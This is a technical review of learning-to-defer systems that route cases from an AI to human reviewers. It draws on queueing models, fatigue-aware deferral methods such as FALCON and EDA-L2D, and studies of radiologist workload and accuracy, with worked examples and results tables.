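### Sending posts to busy moderators

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, extended learning to defer to include a queue for human review. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. In their model, the AI immediately leaves each new post up or takes it down. It also decides whether to send the post to reviewers, who can reverse its decision, and which waiting post they see next.

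The algorithm balances three kinds of loss. Classification loss arises when the AI has seen too few reviewed posts of some type to know whether that type is mostly harmful. The AI learns only from posts that people review, so its choice of which posts to send them determines what it can learn. Idiosyncrasy loss arises because an individual post can differ from the average for its type, however much data the AI has. Delay loss arises while a post that the AI has misjudged waits for a reviewer.

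If the AI already knows the averages, the rule is simple. It sends a post of type $k$ to reviewers when

$$\beta\, r_k\,\ell_k\ \ge\ Q_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the expected loss per period from the AI's best guess, $\ell_k$ is the number of periods people would view the post, and $Q_k$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The weight $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$, where $K$ is the number of types and $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest viewing period. With four types that people view for 100 periods each, $\beta$ is 0.05. If $r_k$ is 0.8, the AI sends posts of that type for review as long as four or fewer are waiting. If $r_k$ is 0.2, it stops once two are waiting.

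Lykouris and Weng bound their rule's regret, which is its average extra loss per period compared with an idealised plan that knows arrivals and staffing in advance. When the number of post types is fixed, this regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\ell_{\max}}$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest time a post stays relevant. Sending every post to people, or none, can produce regret that grows in proportion to $\ell_{\max}$ itself. If posts stay relevant 100 times longer, the worst case becomes 100 times worse for those two policies but only about ten times worse for the rule.

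Learning the averages at the same time is harder. Lykouris and Weng construct a case in which a common approach, favouring types on which the AI has little data, fails. In it, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers never reach a video. The AI therefore gets no data on videos and leaves them all up. The full algorithm avoids this by prioritising, one at a time, posts whose type it needs more data on.

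All of this assumes that reviewers always discover the truth about a post. If they made more mistakes when the queue was long, the AI would also learn from those mistakes.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, studied how the risk threshold for escalation, meaning referral to a human, should change from moment to moment. Their system escalates a task with risk score $s$ when

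$$c_{\text{auto}}(s,\theta)\ \ge\ c_h+\big[V(q+1,\theta)-V(q,\theta)\big]$$

The left side is the expected cost of letting the AI decide, which depends on how reliable the AI currently is ($\theta$). On the right, $c_h$ is the cost of a review, and $V(q,\theta)$ is the lowest expected future cost with $q$ tasks in the queue. The difference in brackets is therefore the cost of the delay from adding one more task to the queue. It works like the shadow price in deferral with a cap, except that it changes with the backlog.

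Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold for escalating a task rises as the backlog grows, so the AI keeps some tasks that it would have escalated with a shorter queue. When the AI becomes less reliable, each decision left to it is riskier, which favours escalating more. But the system can also expect a surge of escalations, which makes reviewers' time more valuable and favours escalating less. The threshold falls only if the first effect is larger, which Wang and Rachev assume for this result.

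They also identify a load above which no threshold works. Suppose a hospital takes 100 X-rays an hour and has a safety standard that limits which ones the AI may decide. When the AI is reliable, eight an hour must go to a radiologist, and when it is unreliable, 30 must. If it is unreliable 20% of the time, the radiologist receives an average of 12.4 an hour but can read only 12. Either the queue grows without limit or the AI decides cases that the standard doesn't allow it to decide. To avoid both, the hospital needs more radiologists, fewer X-rays or a better AI.

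In a simulation of content moderation, the best policy had a 55% lower cost than a fixed threshold. But the fixed threshold was a weak baseline because it made little use of the reviewers. An average of only 0.22 tasks were waiting or under review, which implies that people reviewed about 0.3 tasks a minute when they could have handled at least six. A better comparison is a policy that reacted to the backlog but not to the AI's reliability. The best policy's cost was only 3.5% lower than that one's, though it reduced the rate of severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%.

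Wang and Rachev assume that human accuracy is perfect and constant. For future work, they suggest a model in which people become slower or less accurate as the backlog grows.

### When missed errors come back as work

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI-written drafts, where any error the team misses later comes back to it. In one example, doing a task by hand takes an hour on average, with little variation. Checking a draft takes half an hour, but reviewers miss an error in 15% of drafts, and each missed error takes about two hours and 20 minutes to fix. The average falls to 51 minutes per task, but tasks with a missed error take far longer than the rest, and this variation lengthens the queue.

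The table applies their formula to that example. The total includes both the wait and the work on the task.

| Tasks arriving per hour | Wait, by hand | Wait, AI drafts | Total, by hand | Total, AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 minutes | 12 minutes | 68 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 0.6 | 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 110 minutes | 111 minutes |
| 0.9 | 297 minutes | 187 minutes | 357 minutes | 238 minutes |

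In this example, tasks wait longer with AI drafts when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. But the drafts also save time on the work, so the total time, including the wait, is never much more than a minute longer. The slowdown would be larger if missed errors were rarer but took much longer to fix. On an overloaded team, AI drafts help only if checking them and fixing missed errors takes less time than doing the tasks by hand.

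In this model, reviewers are less likely to miss an error when they spend more time on a draft. When the queue is long, time spent on one draft delays all the others, so the best policy is to check fewer drafts and check them more briefly. In another example, a riskier mix of drafts creates so much congestion that the minimum chance of error at which reviewers check a draft rises from 11% to 33%. However, the model keeps the reviewer's skill fixed, so five minutes of checking catches the same share of errors at the end of an overloaded shift as at the start.

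### If the backlog also causes errors

Now suppose the radiologist from the first table becomes less accurate as the backlog grows. They misread 5% of images when nothing is waiting, and their error rate rises by half a percentage point for each image in the average backlog. Each row includes more referred images than the row above, and the last column shows how often the AI would have to be wrong on those extra images to make referring them worthwhile.

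| Images referred per hour | Radiologist's error rate | Radiologist's errors per hour | AI error rate needed on the extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.3% | 0.32 | – |
| 9 | 6.1% | 0.55 | 8% |
| 10.8 | 9.1% | 0.98 | 24% |
| 11.4 | 14.0% | 1.60 | Over 100% |

Raising the rate from 9 to 10.8 images an hour adds 0.43 errors for 1.8 extra images. This reduces total errors only if the AI would misread more than 24% of those images, even though the radiologist misreads only 9%. Raising the rate from 10.8 to 11.4 would increase total errors even if the AI misread every extra image. The referral index addresses the same problem in a single batch, but in a queue the harm can grow much faster because the backlog does.

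A rule that responds to the current backlog could do better than these averages by referring more cases when few are waiting. If backlogs cause errors, Wang and Rachev's threshold should rise even faster as the backlog grows. Their advice for periods when the AI is unreliable also becomes less certain, because sending more cases to people would make them less accurate when the system depends on them most. The right threshold would then depend on whether people's accuracy or the AI's falls faster.

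A long backlog might also slow people down. If the radiologist in the example read 11 images an hour instead of 12, with referrals still arriving at 10.8 an hour, the average wait would rise from 45 minutes to almost five hours.

### Speeding up, then slowing down

Hospital staff work faster when their load rises, but slow down if it stays high for long. In *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, KC and Terwiesch (2009) analysed 17,000 trips by porters who move patients around a hospital, and the stays of 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients. When the load was 20% higher, porters' trips took about 3% less time. After four hours of unusually heavy load, the porters slowed down.

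The surgical unit showed a similar pattern. Stays were about 20% shorter when load was 10% higher, but about 2% longer when load had been 1% above average for a week. When this sustained overwork was 10% higher, the likelihood of death was 2% higher. Shorter stays may partly reflect earlier discharge rather than faster care, and early discharge was associated with slightly more deaths. The hospital didn't record porters' mistakes, so we can't tell from the study whether porters became less careful when they hurried.

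*Past the Point of Speeding Up* found that as hospitals filled, patients' stays first got longer, then shorter, then longer again once staff could no longer compensate by working harder. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) cites a study by Kuntz and colleagues in which deaths in hospital increased once the workload passed 92.5%.

The standard queue formula assumes that staff work at a constant rate, so it may overstate how much waits grow during a short busy spell and understate how much they grow during a long one. A designer who measured staff only during short busy spells would set the load too high. These studies are weak evidence about how steeply a reviewer's error rate would rise with the backlog, because none of them measured how accurately people judged cases, and patients can die for many reasons besides a wrong decision.

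### Who chooses the next case?

People often choose which case to take next, although queue models usually assume that they follow the order the system sets. KC, Staats and colleagues studied more than 90,000 visits to an emergency department and found that doctors picked easier patients when the department was busier. Doctors who did this got through more work in the short run but were less productive in the long run.

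Radiologists also reorder their lists. In *Discretionary Task Ordering* (2018), Ibanez, Clark and colleagues examined 2.4 million readings and found that radiologists tended to group similar cases and to take those they expected to finish quickly first. When the queue was longer, they read faster but also reordered more, which slowed them down. In most versions of the analysis, a case read out of order took roughly 5% to 10% longer, and the increase was smaller for experienced radiologists. Part of the extra time may be spent looking through the list and choosing a case.

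Cases were randomly assigned to radiologists' queues, which makes it more likely that the reordering itself caused the delay. But the study measured speed, so it can't show whether the order affected accuracy.

Pay can also influence which scans radiologists choose to read. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* reports that low-priority scans had shorter turnaround times when they paid more relative to the work involved, apparently because radiologists picked them up sooner.

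These habits matter for triage because a deferral rule tends to refer difficult cases. If radiologists leave the hardest of those until last, the cases that most need a person will wait longer than average and reach the radiologist later in the shift, when some readers are less accurate. Software that presents the next case would prevent this and save the time spent choosing, although radiologists sometimes have good reasons to change the order, based on information the software lacks.

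### The pull of the preceding case

The order of cases can also affect judgement directly. Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, showed 13 radiologists a blurred shape simulating a lesion on a section of a mammogram for half a second. The radiologists then adjusted a second shape to match it. On average, their answers shifted 13% of the way towards the shape from the previous trial. The effect appeared only when the current and previous shapes were similar and close together on the screen. Students with no medical training showed a similar effect.

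Matching a briefly shown shape is very different from making a diagnosis, and a radiologist can normally look at a lesion for as long as they like. However, *Modeling sequential context effects in diagnostic interpretation of screening mammograms* describes research by Laming in which experienced pathologists reading cervical smears made systematic errors that depended on the previous case.

The effect of the preceding case differs from a decline over a session, such as the mammogram readers' growing reluctance to recall women. If cases come in random order, the preceding case will push some judgements one way and some the other. Accuracy may then be lower throughout the session without a trend. A deferral rule that tracks only time or backlog won't detect the cause.

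The time between cases probably also matters. In Manassi and colleagues' experiment, the effect lasted more than ten seconds, and the Norwegian mammogram readers took about 23 seconds per case late in their sessions. A reader who spends five minutes on each scan may be much less affected.

Grouping similar cases may therefore have a cost as well as a benefit. Ibanez and colleagues found that radiologists read a case about 1% faster when it followed one of the same type and they hadn't chosen the order. But Manassi and colleagues found the strongest pull from earlier cases when similar cases came in a row. A hospital could test the trade-off by randomly grouping or mixing the same kinds of non-urgent scans and comparing reading times and errors.

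## How should a system defer when each case tires the expert?

If each case a radiologist reads makes them less accurate on later ones, a deferral rule that compares only the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's current accuracy ignores how each referral affects the rest of the shift. It can fill the radiologist's most accurate hours with cases that the AI would probably have got right. This problem didn't arise in the model of load within one batch, which assumed that the expert started each batch fresh.

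### Four cases and one expert

Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time on the first two cases they read and 75% of the time after that. Four cases arrive one by one. The AI has an 80% chance of being right on each of the first two and a 55% chance on each of the last two.

| Case | AI's chance of being right | Defer whenever the expert is better | Save the expert for the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
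| 1 | 80% | Expert, 95% | AI, 80% |
| 2 | 80% | Expert, 95% | AI, 80% |
| 3 | 55% | Expert, 75% | Expert, 95% |
| 4 | 55% | Expert, 75% | Expert, 95% |
| Expected correct answers | | 3.40 | 3.50 |

The first rule is what computer scientists call greedy, because it takes the best immediate option every time. To do better, a system has to put a price on the expert's freshness. Let $\rho$ be the number of cases the expert has read, $w(\rho)$ their chance of being right on the next one, and $a_t$ the AI's chance of being right on case $t$. Let $V_{t+1}(\rho)$ be the number of correct answers the system can expect on the remaining cases if it makes the best decisions. It should defer case $t$ when

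$$w(\rho)-a_t\ \ge\ V_{t+1}(\rho)-V_{t+1}(\rho+1)$$

For the first case, the left side is 0.95 − 0.80, or 0.15. The other three cases can yield 2.70 correct answers if the expert is fresh, but only 2.50 if the expert has already read a case. The right side is therefore 0.20, which is larger, so the AI should keep the first case.

The system can outperform the greedy rule even without exact information about which cases are coming. If each case is equally likely to be easy or hard, the best rule gives the expert the hard cases, and gives them easy ones only when they have enough fresh readings left for every remaining case. This rule gets 3.48 cases right on average, compared with 3.45 for the greedy rule.

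Planning doesn't always help. If the AI were 80% accurate on all four cases, both rules would get 3.50 right. The greedy rule is also best when the expert's accuracy depends on the time, not on the number of cases read, as in Mou and colleagues' model, because deferring a case then doesn't affect later ones.

### How FALCON works

Zhang and colleagues built a system called FALCON that learns to plan in this way. It works through a session of $T$ cases and decides after each one arrives whether the AI or the expert should answer. The simulated expert's accuracy follows a curve with a warm-up and a decline:

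$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases}w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & \rho\le\hat\rho L\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\bar\rho L)}} & \rho>\hat\rho L\end{cases}$$

Accuracy starts at $w_0$, rises to $w_{\text{peak}}$ and then falls towards $w_{\text{base}}$. $L$ is the length of the session, $\hat\rho$ is the fraction of it at which accuracy peaks, $\bar\rho$ is the fraction at which accuracy is falling fastest, and $k$ sets how steep the fall is. With the values from one of the researchers' examples and a session of 100 cases, the curve looks like this:

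| Cases the expert has read | 0 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 90% | 100% | 96% | 83% | 73% | 70% |

FALCON treats the session as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions in which each one affects the next. At each step, the state is the current image and the cumulative workload $\rho$, and the choice is whether the expert or the AI answers. The workload rises by one if the expert answers and stays the same if the AI does. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

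The process is "constrained" because the designer also sets a lower limit $d_l$ and an upper limit $d_u$ on the share of cases the expert reads. To get a coverage of about 40%, Zhang and colleagues set these limits at 55% and 65%. During training, FALCON subtracts a penalty from the total reward whenever the share is outside the limits. The size of each penalty depends on a number called a Lagrange multiplier, which adjusts itself:

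$$\lambda_u\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_u+\eta\,(\text{share the expert reads}-d_u)\big)$$

If the expert reads 75% of cases when the limit is 65%, $\lambda_u$ grows and raises the penalty for deferring. Once the share drops below the limit, $\lambda_u$ shrinks. A second multiplier enforces the lower limit in the same way, and $\eta$ controls how quickly both multipliers change.

FALCON learns its policy (the rule that turns a state into a choice) by reinforcement learning, which means trying out decisions and repeating those that lead to more reward. One part of its neural network extracts features from the image, and another carries a summary of the session from case to case. The network outputs the probability of deferring and predicts future reward and future use of the expert. Training makes a decision more likely when its result is better than predicted. The training method, proximal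 policy optimisation, discourages large changes to the policy in any single update because they can make learning unstable.

Each training session has a new simulated expert with a different accuracy curve. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of everyday objects, the experts start at 70% to 90% accuracy, peak at 80% to 100% and fall towards 40% to 50%. FALCON receives the number of cases the expert has read but not the expert's curve, so it has to learn a policy that works reasonably well for all of them.

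### What it achieved

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume constant expertise. They measured the accuracy of the AI and expert together at every coverage from 0% to 100%, then averaged it by calculating the area under the accuracy-coverage curve.

| Dataset | Task | Best other method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday objects, 100 classes | 71.0 | 74.0 |
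| Chaoyang | Colon tissue, four classes | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Flickr10K | Emotions in photographs, eight classes | 63.3 | 64.4 |
| MiceBone | Collagen fibres under a microscope, three classes | 84.6 | 86.1 |

They also tested three patterns of fatigue on CIFAR-100. In one version, they trained every method on the pattern used to test it. In the other, they trained the methods only on the broad range of experts.

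| Fatigue pattern | Best other method, trained on it | FALCON, trained on it | Best other method, broad training | FALCON, broad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained: accuracy stays above 80% | 78.8 | 79.6 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Normal: peaks at about 40 cases, then falls gradually | 73.1 | 76.9 | 71.6 | 76.2 |
| Rapid: falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases | 67.4 | 72.4 | 67.5 | 71.7 |

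When the methods had trained on the pattern, FALCON's lead grew from 0.8 points with a steady expert to 5.0 with one who tired rapidly, as we would expect if the lead came from modelling fatigue.

To test whether memory alone explained the improvement, the researchers gave one of the static methods the same memory layers as FALCON and an estimate of the expert's workload, but trained it in the usual way. It did better than before when the AI decided most cases and worse when the expert decided most. FALCON beat it at every coverage level.

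### Does the gain come from modelling fatigue?

FALCON's own assumptions give a reason for doubt. In its model, the expert's chance of being right on the $j$-th case they read is $w_j$, whichever case that is. If the expert reads $n$ cases in a session, then

$$\text{expected correct answers}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j+\sum_{i\ \text{kept by the AI}}a_i$$

The first sum is the same for any choice of $n$ cases, so it is best to let the AI keep the cases it is most likely to get right. This requires no knowledge of fatigue. A designer could approximate this choice with a fixed cutoff on the AI's confidence.

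The accuracy–coverage curve compares methods when the expert reads the same share of cases, so a model of fatigue should make very little difference at any point on it. Any small difference could arise because coverage is an average over sessions, and counting the cases read can help keep the number per session steady. FALCON may have led mainly because it was better at recognising which images the AI would get wrong. The results don't show whether FALCON would beat a simple confidence cutoff, because none of the four other methods is one.

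FALCON's lead may have grown with fatigue because of how the other methods trained. They learned from simulated answers to every case in a session, so their simulated expert was more tired than one who reads only some of the cases. The ablation can't rule this out, because the two systems differed in training method as well as in planning. A cleaner test would be to train FALCON to value only the reward on the current case and measure how much accuracy it loses.

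Knowing about fatigue is more useful for choosing how many cases to defer. If the designer ranks the cases from hardest to easiest for the AI, the $n$-th case should go to the expert as long as $w_n$ is higher than the AI's chance of getting it right. In the four-case example, the third-ranked case fails this test because $w_3$ is 75% and the AI's chance is 80%.

How much planning for fatigue improves accuracy depends on how fast the expert tires. Suppose 200 cases arrive in random order, and the AI's chance of being right on them is spread evenly from 80% to 100%. The expert starts at 95% accuracy and loses two percentage points for every 100 cases they read. The best plan keeps the same cutoff all session, deferring the 125 cases on which the AI is less than 92.5% likely to be right. The greedy rule starts with a cutoff of 95%, lowers it as the expert tires, and defers about 136 cases.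 On average, the best plan gets 189.4 cases right and the greedy rule gets 189.3, a difference of about one correct answer per 2,000 cases. If the expert lost 20 points per 100 cases, the best plan would defer only 50 cases, and the difference would be about one per 200.

The experts in the benchmark are much closer to the second kind. Even on Chaoyang and MiceBone, where they tire less, their accuracy falls from a peak of at least 90% towards 60–70%. In most of the tests of real radiologists, a full day's work lowered accuracy by a few points at most.

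### The simulated expert

The psychology research that Zhang and colleagues cite as the basis for their curve supports it only loosely. They base the warm-up on Newell and Rosenbloom's research on practice, in which people improve fastest at the start, but the squared term in FALCON's curve makes early improvement the slowest. For the decline, they cite Steven Estes's work on subjective mental workload, which concerns how demanding a task feels rather than how often people get it right.

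Most vigilance experiments found that performance drops steeply at first and then levels off, whereas FALCON models an expert who stays near their peak for a while before declining. Zhang and colleagues argue that the steep early drop is typical of simple, repetitive tasks, and that performance on complex tasks follows an S-shaped curve. Reading screening mammograms is partly repetitive and partly complex. The choice of curve matters because the best number of cases to defer depends on how accurate the expert still is after reading them.

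The main experiments used only simulated experts. For a check they call "real-world", the researchers took a published curve in which radiologists' rate of correct recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. They had a simulated expert follow that curve on the colon tissue images, and FALCON again did best. No people took part, so the check shows only that FALCON can handle another curve similar to those it trained on.

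The curve may not describe overall accuracy. It comes from *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance*, in which Cowley and Gale (1997) analysed a British scheme where radiologists test themselves on a set of films. They found that performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes and that the time of day had no significant effect. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the test has 120 cases, about a third of them cancers, and readers tended to miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms as they went on. If 78% and 66% are the shares of cancers that readers recalled, the 12-point fall would lower overall accuracy by only four points, and a six-point rise in specificity would cancel that out.

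FALCON's reward counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. Like any rule trained on overall accuracy, FALCON may therefore send more cases to readers who have only become stricter about flagging cancer. This could happen with the English mammogram readers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that these readers correctly cleared 95.3% of healthy women in the first 30 cases of the day and 96.5% from the 91st case onwards.

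The simulated expert is also equally likely to be wrong on any image and, when wrong, picks a wrong answer at random. As in the model of load within one batch, this uniform error rate probably exaggerates the benefit of deferring the AI's hardest cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that harder cases may be more tiring, and plan to include this in future work.

If tiredness mainly affects hard cases, the order in which the expert reads them would also matter. Suppose the expert from the four-case example has two easy and two hard images to read, and when tired stays 95% accurate on easy images but drops to 75% on hard ones. They will get 3.80 right on average if they read the hard ones first, but only 3.40 if they read them last. A hospital could reorder non-urgent cases this way, although FALCON has to decide on each case as it arrives.

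In this model, only deferred cases tire the expert. At 90% coverage, the expert reads ten of the session's 100 cases and, on the example curve, would still be 98% accurate at the end, even if the session lasted all night. The model therefore leaves out lost sleep, the time of day and the strain of waiting for something to do.

### Adding rest

FALCON assumes that the expert recovers only between sessions. Zhang and colleagues chose this to separate the effect of deferral from that of short breaks. But if experts can also recover during a session, the timing of deferrals matters even when their number is fixed.

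Suppose an expert's accuracy starts at 95% and drops six percentage points with each case they read. They regain five of those points during the next case the AI handles, but don't regain the sixth that day. The expert reads five of ten cases. If they read the first five in a row, their accuracy falls to 71% by the fifth and averages 83%. If they read every other case, it falls only to 91% and averages 93%. FALCON's workload count would reach five under both schedules.

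Psychologists have proposed a similar split between recoverable and lasting fatigue. *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, a 2021 study of people choosing between effort and rest, introduced a model with three numbers per person: how much recoverable fatigue effort adds, how much of it rest removes, and how much lasting fatigue effort adds.

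Matthews, Pisauro and colleagues (2023), in *Computational mechanisms underlying the dynamics of physical and cognitive fatigue*, tracked people's fatigue during physical and mental work. In one experiment, people could squeeze a grip for a larger reward or rest for a smaller one. In the other, they could do mental arithmetic or, as a rest, add up six zeros. They rated their fatigue from 0 to 100 after every choice. In both experiments, fatigue rose and fell with the effort they had just made, and it predicted whether they would choose to work again. Errors in arithmetic also made people feel more tired, even though they rated their fatigue before learning whether they had been right. If radiologists react in the same way, a rule that sends them only the hardest cases may tire them faster than we would expect from the number of cases.

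Müller, Milton and colleagues (2026), in *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions*, found further support in three experiments with about 40 people each. Participants worked or rested as instructed, so they couldn't avoid fatigue by choosing to rest. The model that best fitted their ratings had one part that rest reduced and one that it did not. However, the work was squeezing a grip, and each rest lasted five seconds. None of these experiments measured whether tired experts make more mistakes.

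There is less evidence from image reading. In *Take a break* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2023), 45 breast screeners read 40 sets of tomosynthesis images, taking about 106 minutes on average. Those who had a break rated their fatigue at 33%, compared with 44% for those who did not, though feeling less tired doesn't necessarily mean reading more accurately. In the English screening data, too, readers' behaviour only partly returns to its earlier state after short breaks, which resembles a mixture of recoverable and lasting change.

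Radiologists don't necessarily get a rest when the AI takes a case. The software may decide in a second, and if other images are waiting, the radiologist opens the next one. Radiologists rest only if they can read cases faster than new ones reach them, or if someone schedules a break.

### Too much work and too little

Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018), in *Scheduling a Human Channel*, worked out when an operator should rest. They track a quantity $x$ called the utilisation ratio, which sums up how busy the operator has recently been:

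$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha\,(b-x)$$

where $b$ is 1 while the operator works and 0 while they rest, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly $x$ responds. Work pushes $x$ towards 1 and rest lets it fall towards 0. The operator has a fixed total time for a fixed number of similar tasks. More time on a task gives a better result, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. The designer also sets a minimum and a maximum for $x$, since people may perform badly when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much.

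Bastopcu and Ulukus prove that the operator should work without a break until $x$ reaches the maximum, then alternate between rest and work, reaching the maximum again at the end of each task. If time runs out before $x$ reaches the maximum, the operator shouldn't rest at all. In one of their examples, $x$ starts at 0.60 and the maximum is 0.85. The operator can work for all seven available time units and finishes at 0.83.

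At the rate that example implies, the operator would reach the maximum after about 7.9 units. From then on, a rest of one unit would allow 4.1 units of work, and a rest of four would allow 9.4. The operator would therefore work 80% of the time with short rests and 70% with long ones. The advantage of short rests follows from the assumption that recovery is fastest at the start of a rest. It would shrink if people needed a few minutes to stop thinking about the last case or to get back into the task.

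The minimum matters for systems with very high coverage. If an operator works only 30% of the time, $x$ averages 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 in the same example. To keep the operator alert, a system might have to send them cases that the AI could decide just as well. FALCON's lower limit on expert use could serve this purpose, but Zhang and colleagues used it only to reach a target coverage, and the simulated expert doesn't lose concentration while waiting.

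Neither limit comes from an experiment. Bastopcu and Ulukus also treat all levels between the two as equally good, so their model can't be used to estimate how many errors a longer rest would prevent. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* models the operator's fatigue, awareness and time spent on each task together. This makes the best plan for a whole mission too complicated to find, so the system plans a limited number of tasks ahead, using average values for unknown quantities, and updates the plan as it goes. A hospital could do the same, because it can predict the next hour's X-rays better than the whole day's.

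Rest also affects how many cases a team can handle. The survey *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes work by Lin and colleagues on a worker whose speed depends on how much they have worked recently. One aim was to find a schedule that keeps the queue from growing without limit while minimizing the share of time the worker is busy.

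With several experts, the system must also choose whom to ask. *How to Maximize Efficiency in Systems with Exhausted Workers* (Sariisik, Bastopcu and colleagues, 2025) models workers who are exhausted by every task and recover slowly. The system can check only a limited number of times whether workers are ready, and it gives tasks only to those it finds fully efficient. The best policy may give no tasks to the workers who would least often be fully efficient even without work, because checks on them are the most likely to be wasted. A hospital could hardly leave a radiologist idle all day for this reason, and the rest of the team would have to read more cases.

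Before using any of these models, a hospital would have to estimate how quickly its own radiologists tire and recover. To do this, it would have to vary the timing and length of breaks separately from the number of cases and measure the radiologists' errors.

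## How can a system follow an expert whose accuracy drifts unpredictably?

A radiologist may read badly after a sleepless night and recover after lunch, and neither change depends on how many cases they have read. FALCON counts only the cases read, so it would miss both changes. A system could instead track whether the expert's recent answers were right. Mou and colleagues built EDA-L2D ("expert-drift-adapted learning to defer"), which can use those results together with each case's position in the session.

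### Adding time to the training loss

In ordinary learning to defer, a network gives each image a score for every label and one more score for deferring. A standard function, softmax, turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one. If $p_k(x)$ is the share of label $k$ and $p_d(x)$ is the share of deferring, training minimises the average of

$$-\log p_y(x)-\mathbb{I}[m=y]\,\log p_d(x)$$

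The first term is small when the correct label has a large share. The second counts only when the expert was right, and is small when deferring has a large share. EDA-L2D uses the same two terms but adds them up over the positions $t$ in a session:

$$\sum_t\Big(-\log p_{y_t}(x_t,t)-\mathbb{I}[m_t=y_t]\,\log p_d(x_t,t)\Big)$$

The score for deferring can now change with $t$, while the label scores still depend only on the image. If $a_t$ is the expert's chance of being right on the image at position $t$, the loss is lowest when

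$$p_d=\frac{a_t}{1+a_t},\qquad p_k=\frac{P(y=k\mid x)}{1+a_t}$$

Both shares have the same denominator, so deferring has the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the AI. Suppose the AI gives a label an 85% probability. If the expert is 95% accurate, deferring has a 49% share and the label has 44%, so the system defers. If the expert's accuracy drops to 81%, deferring has 45% and the label has 47%, so the AI decides.

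EDA-L2D comes in two versions. The first has a separate deferral output for each position, such as 50 outputs for a session of 50 images. It is essentially a timetable, because it receives no information about how the expert is performing that day. The second is a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the session from case to case. At each step it receives the image and whether the expert's last observed answer was right. During training it receives the result of every answer, but in use it receives results only for deferred cases and otherwise reuses the most recent one.

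### Three annotators

Mou and colleagues first tested both versions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of the three online annotators chosen for their distinct patterns of drift. They compared both versions with ordinary learning to defer, trained on the same data without positions.

| Annotator | Accuracy over the session | No time information | One output per position | Recurrent | Recurrent, no feedback |
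|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | Nearly perfect, then collapses after about 120 of 200 images | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| 1004 | Collapses briefly, then recovers | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 54 | Improves, declines in the second half, partly recovers | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The percentages are for the AI and the expert together. Both versions gained most with annotator 454, whose accuracy changed most. They deferred more images while the expert was accurate and fewer once accuracy fell.

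In these simulations, the expert's chance of being wrong at a given position was the same for every image. The researchers therefore also replayed the annotators' 200 real answers, which depend on how hard each image is. The recurrent version outperformed the comparison system by 3.8 points for annotator 454 (95% interval 1.7 to 6.0), 1.8 for annotator 1004 (0.5 to 3.3) and 0.8 for annotator 54 (−0.3 to 1.9).

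The replay shows that the gains persist when some images are harder than others. It doesn't show that the system can predict an annotator's next session, because the researchers estimated each training curve from the same 200 answers they replayed. The system in effect had advance information about where annotator 454's accuracy would collapse. The dataset contains only one session from each annotator, so nobody knows whether this person's accuracy would collapse at the same point on another day.

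Recording 50 shifts from one radiologist would give a hospital only 50 readings at each position in the shift. If the radiologist is right 90% of the time, an estimate from 50 readings has a standard error of about four percentage points, as large as most of the daily declines researchers have measured. The hospital would therefore have to average over neighbouring positions, as Mou and colleagues did with the annotators' curves.

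### What the expert's recent results added

Most of the recurrent version's gain came from learning how accuracy usually changes over a session. When the researchers withheld all feedback, its accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points, and it still beat the comparison system by 3.0, 2.1 and 0.9 points for the three annotators. The network can track its position in the session without feedback, and in this test that position alone indicated how accurate the expert was.

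Even the 0.36 points are uncertain, with a standard error of 0.21 over five training runs. When results arrived only every ten steps, the benefit of feedback fell to 0.15 points. Wrong or missing results reduced it less, to 0.27 points when 30% of the results were wrong and to 0.25 when the system saw only a quarter of the results.

Feedback should matter more when the expert departs from the usual pattern. To test this, the researchers lowered the expert's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points for five steps, without retraining the system.

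| Annotator | Gain without the dip: one output per position | Gain without the dip: recurrent | Gain during a 15-point dip: one output per position | Gain during a 15-point dip: recurrent | Part of the recurrent gain due to feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 3.44 | 3.33 | 2.80 | 2.43 | 0.58 |
| 1004 | 2.01 | 2.15 | 1.38 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 54 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

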